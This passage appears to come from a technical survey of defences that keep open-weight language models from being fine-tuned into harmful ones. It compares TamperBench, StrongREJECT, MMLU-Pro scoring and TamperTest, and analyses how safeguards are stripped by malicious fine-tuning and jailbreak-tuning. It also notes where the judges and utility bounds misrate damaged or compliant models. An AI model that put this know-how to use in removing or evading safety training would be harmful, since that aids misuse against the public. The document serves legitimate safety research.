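whereas the original measures the same kind of loss at points along the 64-step path. Booster's penalty also looks only one step ahead, so in this respect TAR-V is closer to Booster than to the method whose name it shares.

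Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of the biosecurity defence with 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated steps, then attacked each for 1,000 steps. With more simulated steps, the attacker's loss stayed higher and took longer to fall. They did not test a version with only one simulated step, but the trend suggests that it would protect much less well against long attacks.

*Targeted Vaccine* reports a harmful score of 14.97% for T-Vaccine and 19.16% for "TAR" at a harmful share of 10%, and concludes that T-Vaccine is better. These figures probably come from the released code. If so, they show that T-Vaccine beat a one-step variant of TAR, but not how it would compare with the original.

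The hardware also suggests that Liu and colleagues' version of TAR was lighter than the original. They ran all their experiments on a 48 GB graphics card, and their TAR baseline needed 45.5 GB, while Tamirisa and colleagues used eight 80 GB cards. Part of this difference is because Liu and colleagues trained LoRA matrices instead of all the weights, which is another departure from the original.

Testing a cheap variant is reasonable, because many teams can't afford eight large GPUs and a provider may want to know which defence works best at a given cost. The cheap variant is not always worse than T-Vaccine. On Qwen2-7B, its harmful score was 1.80%, compared with 2.40% for T-Vaccine. But anyone publishing such a comparison should report how many steps the simulated attacker takes and which optimiser it uses, and should give the variant its own name.

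The same question arises wherever "TAR" appears as a baseline. Chen and colleagues describe it as adversarial training combined with meta-learning, which fits both versions. In their experiment on Llama-2-7b-Chat, 60.0% of TAR's answers received the highest harm rating after training on 100 harmful examples, compared with 80.0% for the undefended model. This gap is hard to interpret because the two models seem to have been tested on different numbers of questions. TAR's percentages suggest about 30, but the undefended model's starting rate of 0.3% is only possible with nearly 300 or more. The undefended figures for 10 and 100 examples are also identical to those Qi and colleagues published in 2023, so they may come from that paper rather than a new run. Nguyen and colleagues also trained their own TAR to compare with BECON. Its poor score after five epochs would be evidence against the original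 method only if they had simulated the longer attack.

### A weak defence or a faulty port?

When a port fails, the defence may be weak, or the port or its settings may be wrong. Let $e$ be the chance that a defence which really works would still appear to fail for one of the latter reasons, and assume that a weak defence always fails. A failed port then changes the odds that the defence is weak as follows:

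$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1}{e}.$$

As an invented example, if $e$ is 0.5, the failure only doubles the odds. If other checks have reduced $e$ to 0.1, the same failure multiplies them by ten. The useful checks make an error in the port less likely. Testing the authors' checkpoint avoids the port altogether. Running the original code avoids mistakes in rewriting it. Reproducing a published result shows that the port can match the original in at least one setting.

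| Defence | Authors' checkpoint tested | Original code used | Published result reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | — | — | — |
| Triplet | Yes | — | Roughly, for GCG prompts |
| CTRL | — | — | — |
| RSN-Tune | — | Yes, also without effect | — |
| SDD | — | — | Partly |
| T-Vaccine | — | Mostly copied into the port | Partly, with less harm than reported |
| TAR | Yes | Copied into the port | Same attacks, different measure |

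A dash means that Hossain and colleagues report no such check.

The port of the triplet defence has some of the best supporting evidence. The authors' checkpoint and the port both did little better than no defence under the full malicious attacks, so a mistake in the port can't explain the result. Samuel Simko, the first author of the triplet paper, also co-wrote TamperBench, which makes a basic misunderstanding of the method less likely. The port of TAR has similar support from the original code and checkpoint.

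Settings copied along with a defence's code may not suit another model. The T-Vaccine port behaved well on Llama-2-7B in its validation test, but Llama 3 lost most of its MMLU-Pro score when the port was applied. The settings may have been wrong for the newer models. Or T-Vaccine may damage general knowledge on Llama-2-7B too, since Liu and colleagues measured usefulness only by accuracy on the fine-tuned task. Testing the Llama-2 model on MMLU-Pro before fine-tuning would help decide between these explanations.

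Chen and colleagues classify Booster and T-Vaccine as methods for pretrained models, and they tested both only on the version of Llama-2-7B without safety training. Hossain and colleagues also applied them to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training. A poor result on that model could arise because the methods weren't intended for safety-trained models, but a developer would still want to know about it.

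For Booster, the validation test shows that the port has some effect, but not that it matches the original. Poor settings are a less likely explanation for a poor result, because retuning Booster helped against a weakened attack but not against a strong one. CTRL's port is the least certain. Besides the change in training length and the damage to general knowledge, about a fifth of its answers contained phrases such as "Rewritten response". These came from the instructions for rewriting the training data, some of which had evidently leaked into the text the model learned from. Until somebody cleans the data and retrains the model, a poor result from this port is little evidence against CTRL itself.

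## What do the safety and capability scores measure?

CTRL's lower StrongREJECT score may partly reflect damage to the model, and every result in TamperBench is hard to interpret for the same reason. Hossain and colleagues describe an attacked model mainly by its StrongREJECT score, for harmfulness, and its MMLU-Pro score, for capability. Their conclusions about a defence are reliable only to the extent that these two scores reflect what an attacker would gain.

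### How StrongREJECT rates an answer

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) wrote *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* to correct exaggerated claims about jailbreak prompts. One team had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, most of the answers were empty or incoherent. Many earlier tests had counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success.

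StrongREJECT consists of 313 harmful requests and a method for scoring the answers. The requests cover illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content, with at least 50 in each category. Souly and colleagues kept a request only if the leading models refused it and a moderately capable model could answer it. They also required that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, so that publishing a model's answers would not spread dangerous information. This requirement makes the answers easy to grade, but the test can't measure whether a model can provide information that is hard to find.

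To score an answer, a second language model reads it together with the request and a set of instructions. This judge reasons in writing and then gives three marks: whether the model refused ($r$, which is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise), how specific the answer is ($s$, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is ($c$, also from 1 to 5). After rescaling the last two to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - r) \times \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s-1}{4} + \frac{c-1}{4}\right).$$

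A compliant answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does compliant gibberish with the lowest rating on both. The formula does not account for whether the answer is correct, so fluent instructions that would fail in practice can still score close to 1.

Souly and colleagues counted quality as well as refusal because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. They applied 37 jailbreak methods to Dolphin, a model already trained not to refuse, so any change in its score had to come from the quality of its answers. The methods that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning can do similar damage, which a count of refusals would not show.

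The scoring has two versions. The rubric evaluator sends the instructions to a general-purpose model, usually GPT-4o-mini. The fine-tuned evaluator is a copy of the small open-weight model Gemma 2B that Souly and colleagues trained on about 15,000 answers marked by the rubric evaluator. It runs on a single graphics card and doesn't change when a provider updates its service, but its training marks came from another model, not directly from human judgements.

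### Agreement with human raters

Souly and colleagues checked both versions against the scores that five paid raters gave to 1,361 answers from four models under 17 jailbreak methods. They treated the median of the five ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1, as the correct score. The table gives each evaluator's bias (its average difference from the raters) and its average error (the average size of that difference, ignoring direction). The last column shows how closely each evaluator's ranking of the jailbreak methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the raters' ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

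| Evaluator | Bias | Average error, all answers | Average error, answers rated above 0 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.900 |
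| StrongREJECT, rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

Searching for refusal phrases tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, but HarmBench's judge did almost as well as StrongREJECT. Simko and colleagues had blamed HarmBench's judge when it rated their triplet-defence model much less favourably than StrongREJECT did, but its performance in this comparison doesn't support distrusting it in general. It could still do badly on the strange text that embedding attacks can produce, since none of the 17 methods was an embedding attack.

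The small errors in the third column owe a lot to answers that were easy to mark. Answers that the raters scored 0 received an average of 0.039 from the rubric evaluator. If $f$ is the share of such answers, then

$$0.039f + 0.196(1-f) = 0.077,$$

which makes $f$ about 0.76. Three-quarters of the answers were therefore entirely harmless in the raters' view. A model that has lost its refusals produces far fewer of these, so the errors of 0.196 and 0.244 are a better guide to how accurately StrongREJECT marks its answers.

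The same reasoning gives the bias $b$ on the answers that were at least partly harmful. For the rubric evaluator,

$$0.76 \times 0.039 + 0.24\,b = 0.012,$$

so $b$ is about −0.07. The fine-tuned evaluator gave the harmless answers 0.035 on average and had an overall bias of −0.023, which makes its $b$ about −0.21. Both versions underrate harmful answers, and the fine-tuned one does so by about a fifth of the scale. Its overall bias is close to zero only because small overestimates on many harmless answers offset large underestimates on fewer harmful ones.

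The number of requests also limits precision. For 313 requests, Souly and colleagues calculate with 90% confidence that a score is within 0.046 of its true value, even in the worst case, where half the answers score 0 and half score 1. They consider this accurate enough for developing attacks, but recommend larger tests for a definitive measure of a model's robustness.

### What one average hides

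Hossain and colleagues report the three marks separately for several models, averaged over the deliberately harmful attacks. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to those averages. "Base" models have only been pretrained, while the others were also trained to follow instructions.

| Attacked model | Refusal | Specificity | Convincingness | Calculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
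| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.10 | 4.82 | 4.75 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.10 | 4.78 | 4.71 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.11 | 4.73 | 4.64 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.10 | 4.80 | 4.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.15 | 4.60 | 4.51 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.09 | 4.76 | 4.65 | 0.84 |

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the calculation is $0.90 \times (0.955 + 0.9375)/2 = 0.85$, which matches the published score. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it gives 0.846, and the published score is 0.84. A small mismatch is expected because the formula applies to each answer separately, and the product of averages needn't equal the average of products.

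The separate marks help explain why one model scores lower than another. Qwen3-4B, for example, scores about 0.09 below its base version. It would have scored 0.81 if it had refused as rarely as the base version, so extra refusals account for somewhat more than half of the gap and weaker answers account for the rest.

A model can also score lower mainly because its answers are weak. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has about 0.6 billion weights, averages 0.76 on StrongREJECT after the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-weight version. Their refusal rates are similar, at 0.12 and 0.10. If the small model refused as rarely as the larger one, it would still score only about 0.78, so about three-quarters of the gap comes from vaguer and less convincing answers. Someone who ranked models by StrongREJECT alone could mistake these weaker answers for better resistance to tampering.

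Low scores before an attack can mislead for the same reason. Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from each of several models. Nine of the ten from the untampered base version of Llama-3-1B continued the user's request without answering it. Five of the answers from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B were refusals and the other five were incoherent. After LoRA fine-tuning, one was incoherent and seven replied to the request, so fine-tuning seems to have made the model more coherent as well as more willing to answer. Ten answers are too few to measure how common this is, but a defence that produced the same incoherence would look safe on StrongREJECT.

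StrongREJECT also has no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. TamperBench includes a separate test for unnecessary refusals, XSTest, which consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### The same models under two judges

Switching from the rubric evaluator to the fine-tuned one changes how effective a defence appears. The table shows the average scores of three released versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct after the malicious attacks.

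| Defence | Rubric evaluator | Fine-tuned evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Triplet | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| TAR | At most 0.62 | 0.41 |

The triplet defence makes no difference to the rubric evaluator's score, but it lowers the fine-tuned evaluator's score by 0.06, or about 8%. The comparison with human raters gives some reason to prefer the rubric result, because the fine-tuned evaluator underrates harmful answers and makes larger errors on them. That comparison suggests that the fine-tuned evaluator would score harmful answers about 0.13 lower than the rubric evaluator. Here it scores 0.09 lower for the undefended model and 0.15 lower for the triplet model. The triplet model may therefore write harmful answers in a form that the fine-tuned evaluator marks down slightly more, which would not make them any less useful to an attacker.

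TAR's entry in the rubric column is an upper limit. By the rubric evaluator's count, the attacked TAR model refused 38% of requests, so it could not have scored above 0.62 even if all its other answers had been perfectly specific and convincing. The undefended model refused 10%. TAR therefore lowers the score by at least 0.23 under the rubric evaluator and by 0.35 under the fine-tuned one, which is a benefit in both cases, though its size is uncertain.

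Papers should therefore name the evaluator behind each StrongREJECT score. In the first version of TamperBench, the rubric evaluator gave Qwen3-8B an average score of 0.74 after malicious attacks, while the fine-tuned evaluator gave it 0.57. If one paper reported 0.74 for an undefended model and another reported 0.57 for a defended one, a reader could easily mistake the difference between evaluators for the effect of the defence.

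### MMLU-Pro and the utility bound

MMLU-Pro measures whether an attacked model can still answer difficult questions. It covers 14 subjects, including biology, engineering and philosophy, with up to ten options per question. Hossain and colleagues show the model five worked examples and ask it to reason before choosing an answer. They run each attack with 40 different configurations, discard those that lower the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value, and report the most harmful of the rest.

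Without this rule, the utility bound, the search can select a configuration that ruins the model's capabilities. In the first version of the benchmark, the full fine-tuning configuration that maximised harmfulness for the ReFAT model also reduced its MMLU-Pro score from 40% to zero.

Hossain and colleagues use 560 questions to keep the cost down, and this introduces some sampling error. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error of its score is

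$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{560}} \approx 0.021$$

for a model that scores about 0.45, like undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct. Such a model may lose up to 0.045 under the 10% rule, which is only about two standard errors.

Suppose an attack lowers the model's true accuracy by 15%, from 0.45 to about 0.38. The model should fail the rule, but it would pass by chance about 14% of the time, depending on which questions were drawn, even if the original score were exactly right. With the 140 questions in the first version of the benchmark, it would pass almost 30% of the time. The procedure then reports the most harmful configuration that passed, so a damaged but very compliant model has a fair chance of becoming the published result. Retesting only the selected configuration on new questions would catch many of these cases with little extra work.

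### When the defence has already done the damage

The released TAR model scores 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the undefended model scores about 0.45. Part of this gap comes from the format of the answers. The TAR model sometimes gives the text of an option without its letter, and the program that collects the answers counts the reply as wrong. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model mark the replies instead, the score rose to 0.24. Format therefore explains roughly a fifth of the gap, and the rest is a real loss of ability.

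The utility bound does not penalise this loss, because it compares each attacked model with the same model before the attack. To count as successful, an attack must leave the undefended model with a score of at least 0.405, but it only needs to leave TAR with 0.162. A tampered TAR model that could do very little would therefore still count as a success for the attacker. The permitted drop for TAR, 0.018, is also barely larger than the standard error at TAR's score, 0.016, so chance has more influence on which configurations pass.

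The rule is even less meaningful for a badly damaged model. Hossain and colleagues' ports of CTRL and T-Vaccine left Llama 3 8B models scoring about 0.08. An attacked version would pass with a score of 0.072, which is less than it could get by guessing.

It is better to report the capability lost to the defence as a separate figure, and to print the attacked model's actual MMLU-Pro score next to its StrongREJECT score. Measuring every attacked model against the undefended one would set a consistent standard, but an attack on TAR could then succeed only if it also restored the lost ability, so a defence could get a perfect result by ruining the model. A developer who can't accept a drop from 0.45 to 0.18 can't use TAR, even if its lower harmfulness survives an attack.

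### Do other tests move with these two?

A benchmark can rely on one safety test and one capability test only if other tests would lead to similar conclusions. To check this, Hossain and colleagues measured how much each attack changed each test's score across 48 combinations of six models and eight attacks, then calculated rank correlations between the changes. A correlation of 1 means two tests rank the attacks in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

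| Changes compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro and five other capability tests | 0.46 to 0.69 |
| IFEval and MT-Bench | 0.92 |
| StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench | 0.71 |
| StrongREJECT and SafetyGap | 0.66 |
| StrongREJECT and Policy-Eval | 0.54 |
| StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro | −0.39 |

The five capability tests are MBPP (simple Python programs), Minerva-Math, MT-Bench, LiveBench-Coding and the WMDP questions on hazardous subjects. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, Policy-Eval rates answers against a usage policy, and SafetyGap measures how readily a model helps with biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

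Some of these tests could stand in for MMLU-Pro. In the 28 cases where the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores on IFEval, MT-Bench, Minerva-Math and LiveBench-Coding usually fell by a similar proportion. MBPP and WMDP scores tended to fall by less, so a tester who relied on either could miss serious damage. WMDP also failed to detect knowledge that a supposedly unlearned model still had, which is another reason to doubt it as a substitute. LAB-Bench scores had no correlation with MMLU-Pro scores, which is a problem because LAB-Bench tests biology research skills that would matter a great deal to someone planning a biological attack.

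Hossain and colleagues conclude that safety and capability changes are largely independent. That seems a little too strong given the correlation of −0.39, which suggests that attacks that made a model more harmful also tended to reduce its capability more. But they are right that neither kind of test can replace the other.

The correlations may also depend on which models are tested. In the first version of the benchmark, which compared 16 attacked copies of two Qwen models, changes in mathematics scores were only weakly related to changes in MMLU-Pro scores. In the later, larger comparison, mathematics was one of the better substitutes for MMLU-Pro. The test format had also changed, so the choice of models may not fully explain the difference. The 48 combinations in the larger comparison come from only six models, and other models could give different correlations.

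### Compliance and the ability to help

A high StrongREJECT score and an intact MMLU-Pro score still don't show that a tampered model could help with something seriously dangerous. Compliance is one requirement for that, and relevant ability is another. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure the two separately and multiply them:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{compliance rate} \times \text{accuracy on WMDP}.$$

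They define the safety gap as the difference in this product between a model with its safeguards removed and the same model as released.

Dombrowski and colleagues measure compliance with a new set of questions, because StrongREJECT deals mostly with common crimes. They had a language model generate 283 questions on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyber attacks, and they use the StrongREJECT evaluator to judge whether an answer complies. They measure ability with the WMDP questions, scored in the usual way by the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters. A refusal can't lower this score, because the model doesn't have to write an answer.

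The invented figures below show how the two parts combine.

| | Compliance | Accuracy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, as released | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Large model, safeguards removed | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Small model, as released | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Small model, safeguards removed | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Fine-tuning makes both models equally compliant, but the safety gap is 0.66 for the large model and 0.35 for the small one. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, and the gap grew with model size.

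The product is a rough estimate. Guessing gives 25% on WMDP, so a fully compliant model that knew nothing about weapons would still score 0.25. Multiplying two averages ignores whether the model complies on the subjects it knows well. Choosing the right option in a multiple-choice test is also much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. Dombrowski and colleagues would prefer realistic requests with answers checked by experts, but they know of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous.

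OpenAI came closer to a direct test before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), its researchers fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model as an attacker might with over a million dollars' worth of computing time. They began with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, stayed about the same.

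Wallace and colleagues then tried to make the model better at biology by training it to use a web browser and giving it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. Its scores improved considerably on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. The released model scored zero on one set of long-form questions because it refused to answer them, and the fine-tuned model outscored human experts on them. The fine-tuned model still scored well below the experts at finding errors in protocols, a task where refusals had not been the obstacle.

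StrongREJECT would detect this second kind of improvement poorly. A model that has stopped refusing may already score near the top of the scale, since the requests need only information that is easy to find. The utility bound would also miss the improvement, because it checks only for lost ability. An attacker who adds specialist training could therefore produce a model that is more dangerous than it appears from the benchmark's scores.

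Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with existing ones, a comparison that a StrongREJECT score doesn't provide. On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, and this comparison contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with a browser.

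The comparison with other open-weight models is less certain, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models in the same way and so probably underestimated their capabilities. If so, the scores overstate how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do. The results also cover only models from mid-2025, so a developer would have to repeat the work for a more capable release.

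The released defences that Hossain and colleagues attacked were all versions of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. A model of this size is convenient for studying whether refusals survive fine-tuning, because repeating each attack many times takes little compute. But Dombrowski and colleagues' results suggest that a small model's refusals matter much less than a large model's, and a defence that protects a small model may not protect a large one.

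## How are many attack results turned into one verdict, and what does it cover?

TamperBench runs nine kinds of attack on each model, with 40 configurations of each attack, so testing one defence takes 360 runs. Hossain and colleagues reduce each attack $a$ to one number, $s_a$, the StrongREJECT score of the most harmful configuration within the utility bound. This leaves nine numbers per defence, and the choice between defences can depend on how those numbers are combined.

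### Summaries over a set of attacks

Let $A$ be the full set of attacks, $M$ the malicious ones, and $N$ the benign ones. The worst-case score, the malicious average and the benign average are

$$SR_{\max} = \max_{a \in A} s_a, \qquad SR_{\text{mal-avg}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{a \in M} s_a, \qquad SR_{\text{ben-avg}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{a \in N} s_a.$$

The worst-case score measures how harmful the model becomes under the most effective attack in the set. Adding attacks can raise this score but never lower it, so scores from different sets of attacks are not comparable. The score also tends to be a little too high because it is the maximum of noisy results.

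The malicious average measures how well the model withstands the whole set of attacks, so it depends on which attacks testers include. Three of TamperBench's nine attacks are versions of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, so this one method has a large weight. The average is a poor measure of how much searching an attacker would have to do, although Hossain and colleagues also use it as a sign of this. Each $s_a$ is already the best of 40 trials, so an attack that works in one configuration counts as much as one that works in all 40. The share of configurations that succeed would be a better measure of search effort.

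The benign average, which is meant to show the risk of accidents, probably overstates the risk from ordinary use. Hossain and colleagues select the most harmful configuration for the benign attacks too, but an honest user doesn't tune the learning rate to make a model more harmful.

### Summaries over the length of an attack

None of these scores shows how long a safeguard lasted. If $H(t)$ is the model's harmfulness after $t$ steps of an attack, its breaking point is

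$$T_\tau = \min\{t : H(t) \ge \tau\},$$

where $\tau$ is the level of harmfulness that counts as a failure. This measures what an attacker has to spend, and $t$ can equally stand for harmful examples or money. The result depends on the choice of $\tau$, and it ignores everything that happens after the break.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a summary of the whole run. They test the model at regular intervals during fine-tuning and multiply two scores each time:

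$$\text{TRS}(t) = \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t), \qquad \text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{TRS}(t)\, dt.$$

TRS is the tamper resistance score at step $t$, and TRI, the tamper resistance integral, is the sum of those scores over all $T$ steps. A 500-step run could then score up to 500, but every published value is below 1, so Dahlgren and Muhamed evidently divided the sum by $T$. The integral measures how far the model stayed both safe and useful during fine-tuning. They multiply the safety and usefulness scores at each step because multiplying two separate totals would reward a model that was safe at one time and useful at another.

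### Two defences that change places

Suppose a tester runs one attack on two defended models and measures their harmfulness every 100 steps. All the figures here are invented.

| Steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Defence B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Defence A has damaged its model, which scores 0.35 on a capability test throughout, while B's model scores 0.70. Two other malicious attacks bring A's harmfulness to 0.30 and 0.35, and B's to 0.65 and 0.60. Benign fine-tuning brings A's to 0.10 and B's to 0.25. The summaries below take safety as $1 - H(t)$.

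| Summary | Defence A | Defence B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case score | 0.85 | 0.70 | B |
| Malicious average | 0.50 | 0.65 | A |
| Benign average | 0.10 | 0.25 | A |
| Steps until harmfulness reaches 0.5 | 400 | 100 | A |
| Tamper resistance integral | 0.23 | 0.28 | B |

B wins on the integral only because A's model is less capable. A was safer on average during the run, scoring 0.66 to B's roughly 0.40. The worst-case result also depends on the attack budget. If the tester had stopped the first attack at 300 steps, A's worst score would have been 0.35 and A would have won.

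### What TamperTest found

Dahlgren and Muhamed fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps and tested them every 100. They used four attacks, each with different data: scientific papers on biology, synthetic conversations about biology, a collection of hazardous biology texts, and harmless text followed by hazardous text. All four trained every weight at the same learning rate, $2\times10^{-5}$. They measured safety as the share of biosecurity questions from WMDP that the model got wrong, and capability as its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC (a set of science questions). To save computation, they used 100 questions from each test.

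| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with latent adversarial training (LAT) | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with circuit breakers | 0.297 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.194 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with TAR | 0.145 |

The two best models have no added defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3 may owe its result to carefully selected training data. They conclude that LAT strikes the best balance among the three defences and outperforms the undefended baseline. They also conclude that TAR achieves safety but leaves the model unable to work properly.

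The evidence for LAT is weak. It leads the baseline by only 0.005, and the baseline is Llama 3.1, while the defences started from the earlier Llama 3. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the batch size for the baseline, its TRI changed by 0.022. That is more than LAT's lead and more than the 0.019 by which circuit breakers trail the baseline. Only TAR differs from the baseline by clearly more than 0.022. Dahlgren and Muhamed take the change as a sign of stability, since scores across all the models range from 0.145 to 0.358.

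TAR's poor result is consistent with the gibberish that Qi and colleagues found in its answers, but the safety half of the score is misleading because it counts unusable answers as safe. An average safety of 0.917 means that the model answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its average capability, 0.144, is also below what guessing would give on four-option questions.

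The integral also depends on a model's starting score. If fine-tuning changed nothing, the TRI would equal that score, so a model that knows little biology but does well on general questions can rank high without resisting fine-tuning. A model that guessed every answer would get about $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.19$, roughly the score of Llama 3.2 1B. Reporting the starting score next to the TRI would help separate its effect from that of resistance to fine-tuning.

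Another problem is that the TRI falls when the attacked model loses capability, even though that loss also hinders the attacker. SDD is designed to cause this loss, so it would score lower on the TRI for working as intended.

Following the whole run does catch changes that a test at the end would miss. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that safety and capability sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack. The test had few questions, so some of these recoveries may reflect only a few changed answers. Since an attacker can save the model at any step, the most harmful point in the run matters more for security than the average.

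### For and against the worst case

The argument for using the worst-case score is that an attacker who knows that one of nine methods works has no reason to use the other eight, so a defence with a good average score does not stop them. If the attacker then shares the resulting model, even an expensive attack may cost little per download.

The main objection to the worst-case score is that it doesn't measure how much fine-tuning an attack needs. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard, that amount is all a defence can change. Scores at a generous budget also make it hard to tell models apart. In TamperBench, the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights all have worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

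Reporting only the worst case can miss a defence's benefit against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited a LoRA attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned Booster's settings against it. On Qwen3-8B, Booster then reduced the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every defence setting they tried. Booster therefore increased the effort needed to attack this model, but two attack strengths are too few to show by how much.

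A cost curve would show this directly. For each budget $b$, it gives the highest score that any attack within that budget achieves:

$$C(b) = \max_{a:\ \text{cost}(a) \le b} s_a.$$

The worst-case score is the height of this curve at one budget, and the breaking point is the budget at which it first reaches $\tau$. The curve still assumes that attackers pick the best method, and it also shows whether a defence forces them to use a larger budget. It is probably the best summary discussed here, but it is computationally demanding. TamperBench's procedure would need another 360 runs for each additional budget, although the shorter runs would use less compute each.

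TamperTest tests a long run at intermediate steps, which takes less compute than a separate run for each number of steps but can make a defence look stronger than it is. An attacker with only 100 steps could choose a learning rate suited to that length, and so might produce a more harmful model than the one at step 100 of a 500-step run.

### Models that never learned the knowledge

TamperBench's verdicts apply only to safeguards that make a model refuse. Hossain and colleagues note that they did not test defences that keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The most detailed test of that approach is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text.

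They removed biology text that could be relevant to weapons before training began. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms and flagged those that contained at least two, about 8% of the main training set. The "strong filter" model was trained without any of the flagged documents. For the "weak filter" model, a small classifier was used to check the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens, and the harmless ones were put back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

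O'Brien and colleagues measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP's biosecurity questions. Many of these can be answered without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% right, and three other language models picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 without seeing the question. The last column leaves out those 405.

| Model, before any attack | All questions | Guessable questions | Remaining 868 |
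|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered models still score above chance, but they are close to it when they have to evaluate each answer without seeing the other options. General ability hardly changed, with the weak-filter model scoring 44.7% on MMLU and the unfiltered one 45.7%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology texts for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They ran two attacks that trained all the weights and two that used LoRA. The filtered models resisted these attacks better than unfiltered models with circuit breakers, with or without LAT. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over existing defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly defeated circuit breakers.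 TAR and RepNoise had failed similar checks with unrelated data.

Their attack was also larger than earlier ones, though by less than the number of steps suggests. The table uses the maximum values they collected from earlier papers. Its last column multiplies batch size by steps, which gives an upper limit on how many examples the model processed.

| Test | Largest batch | Most steps | Examples processed, at most |
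|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

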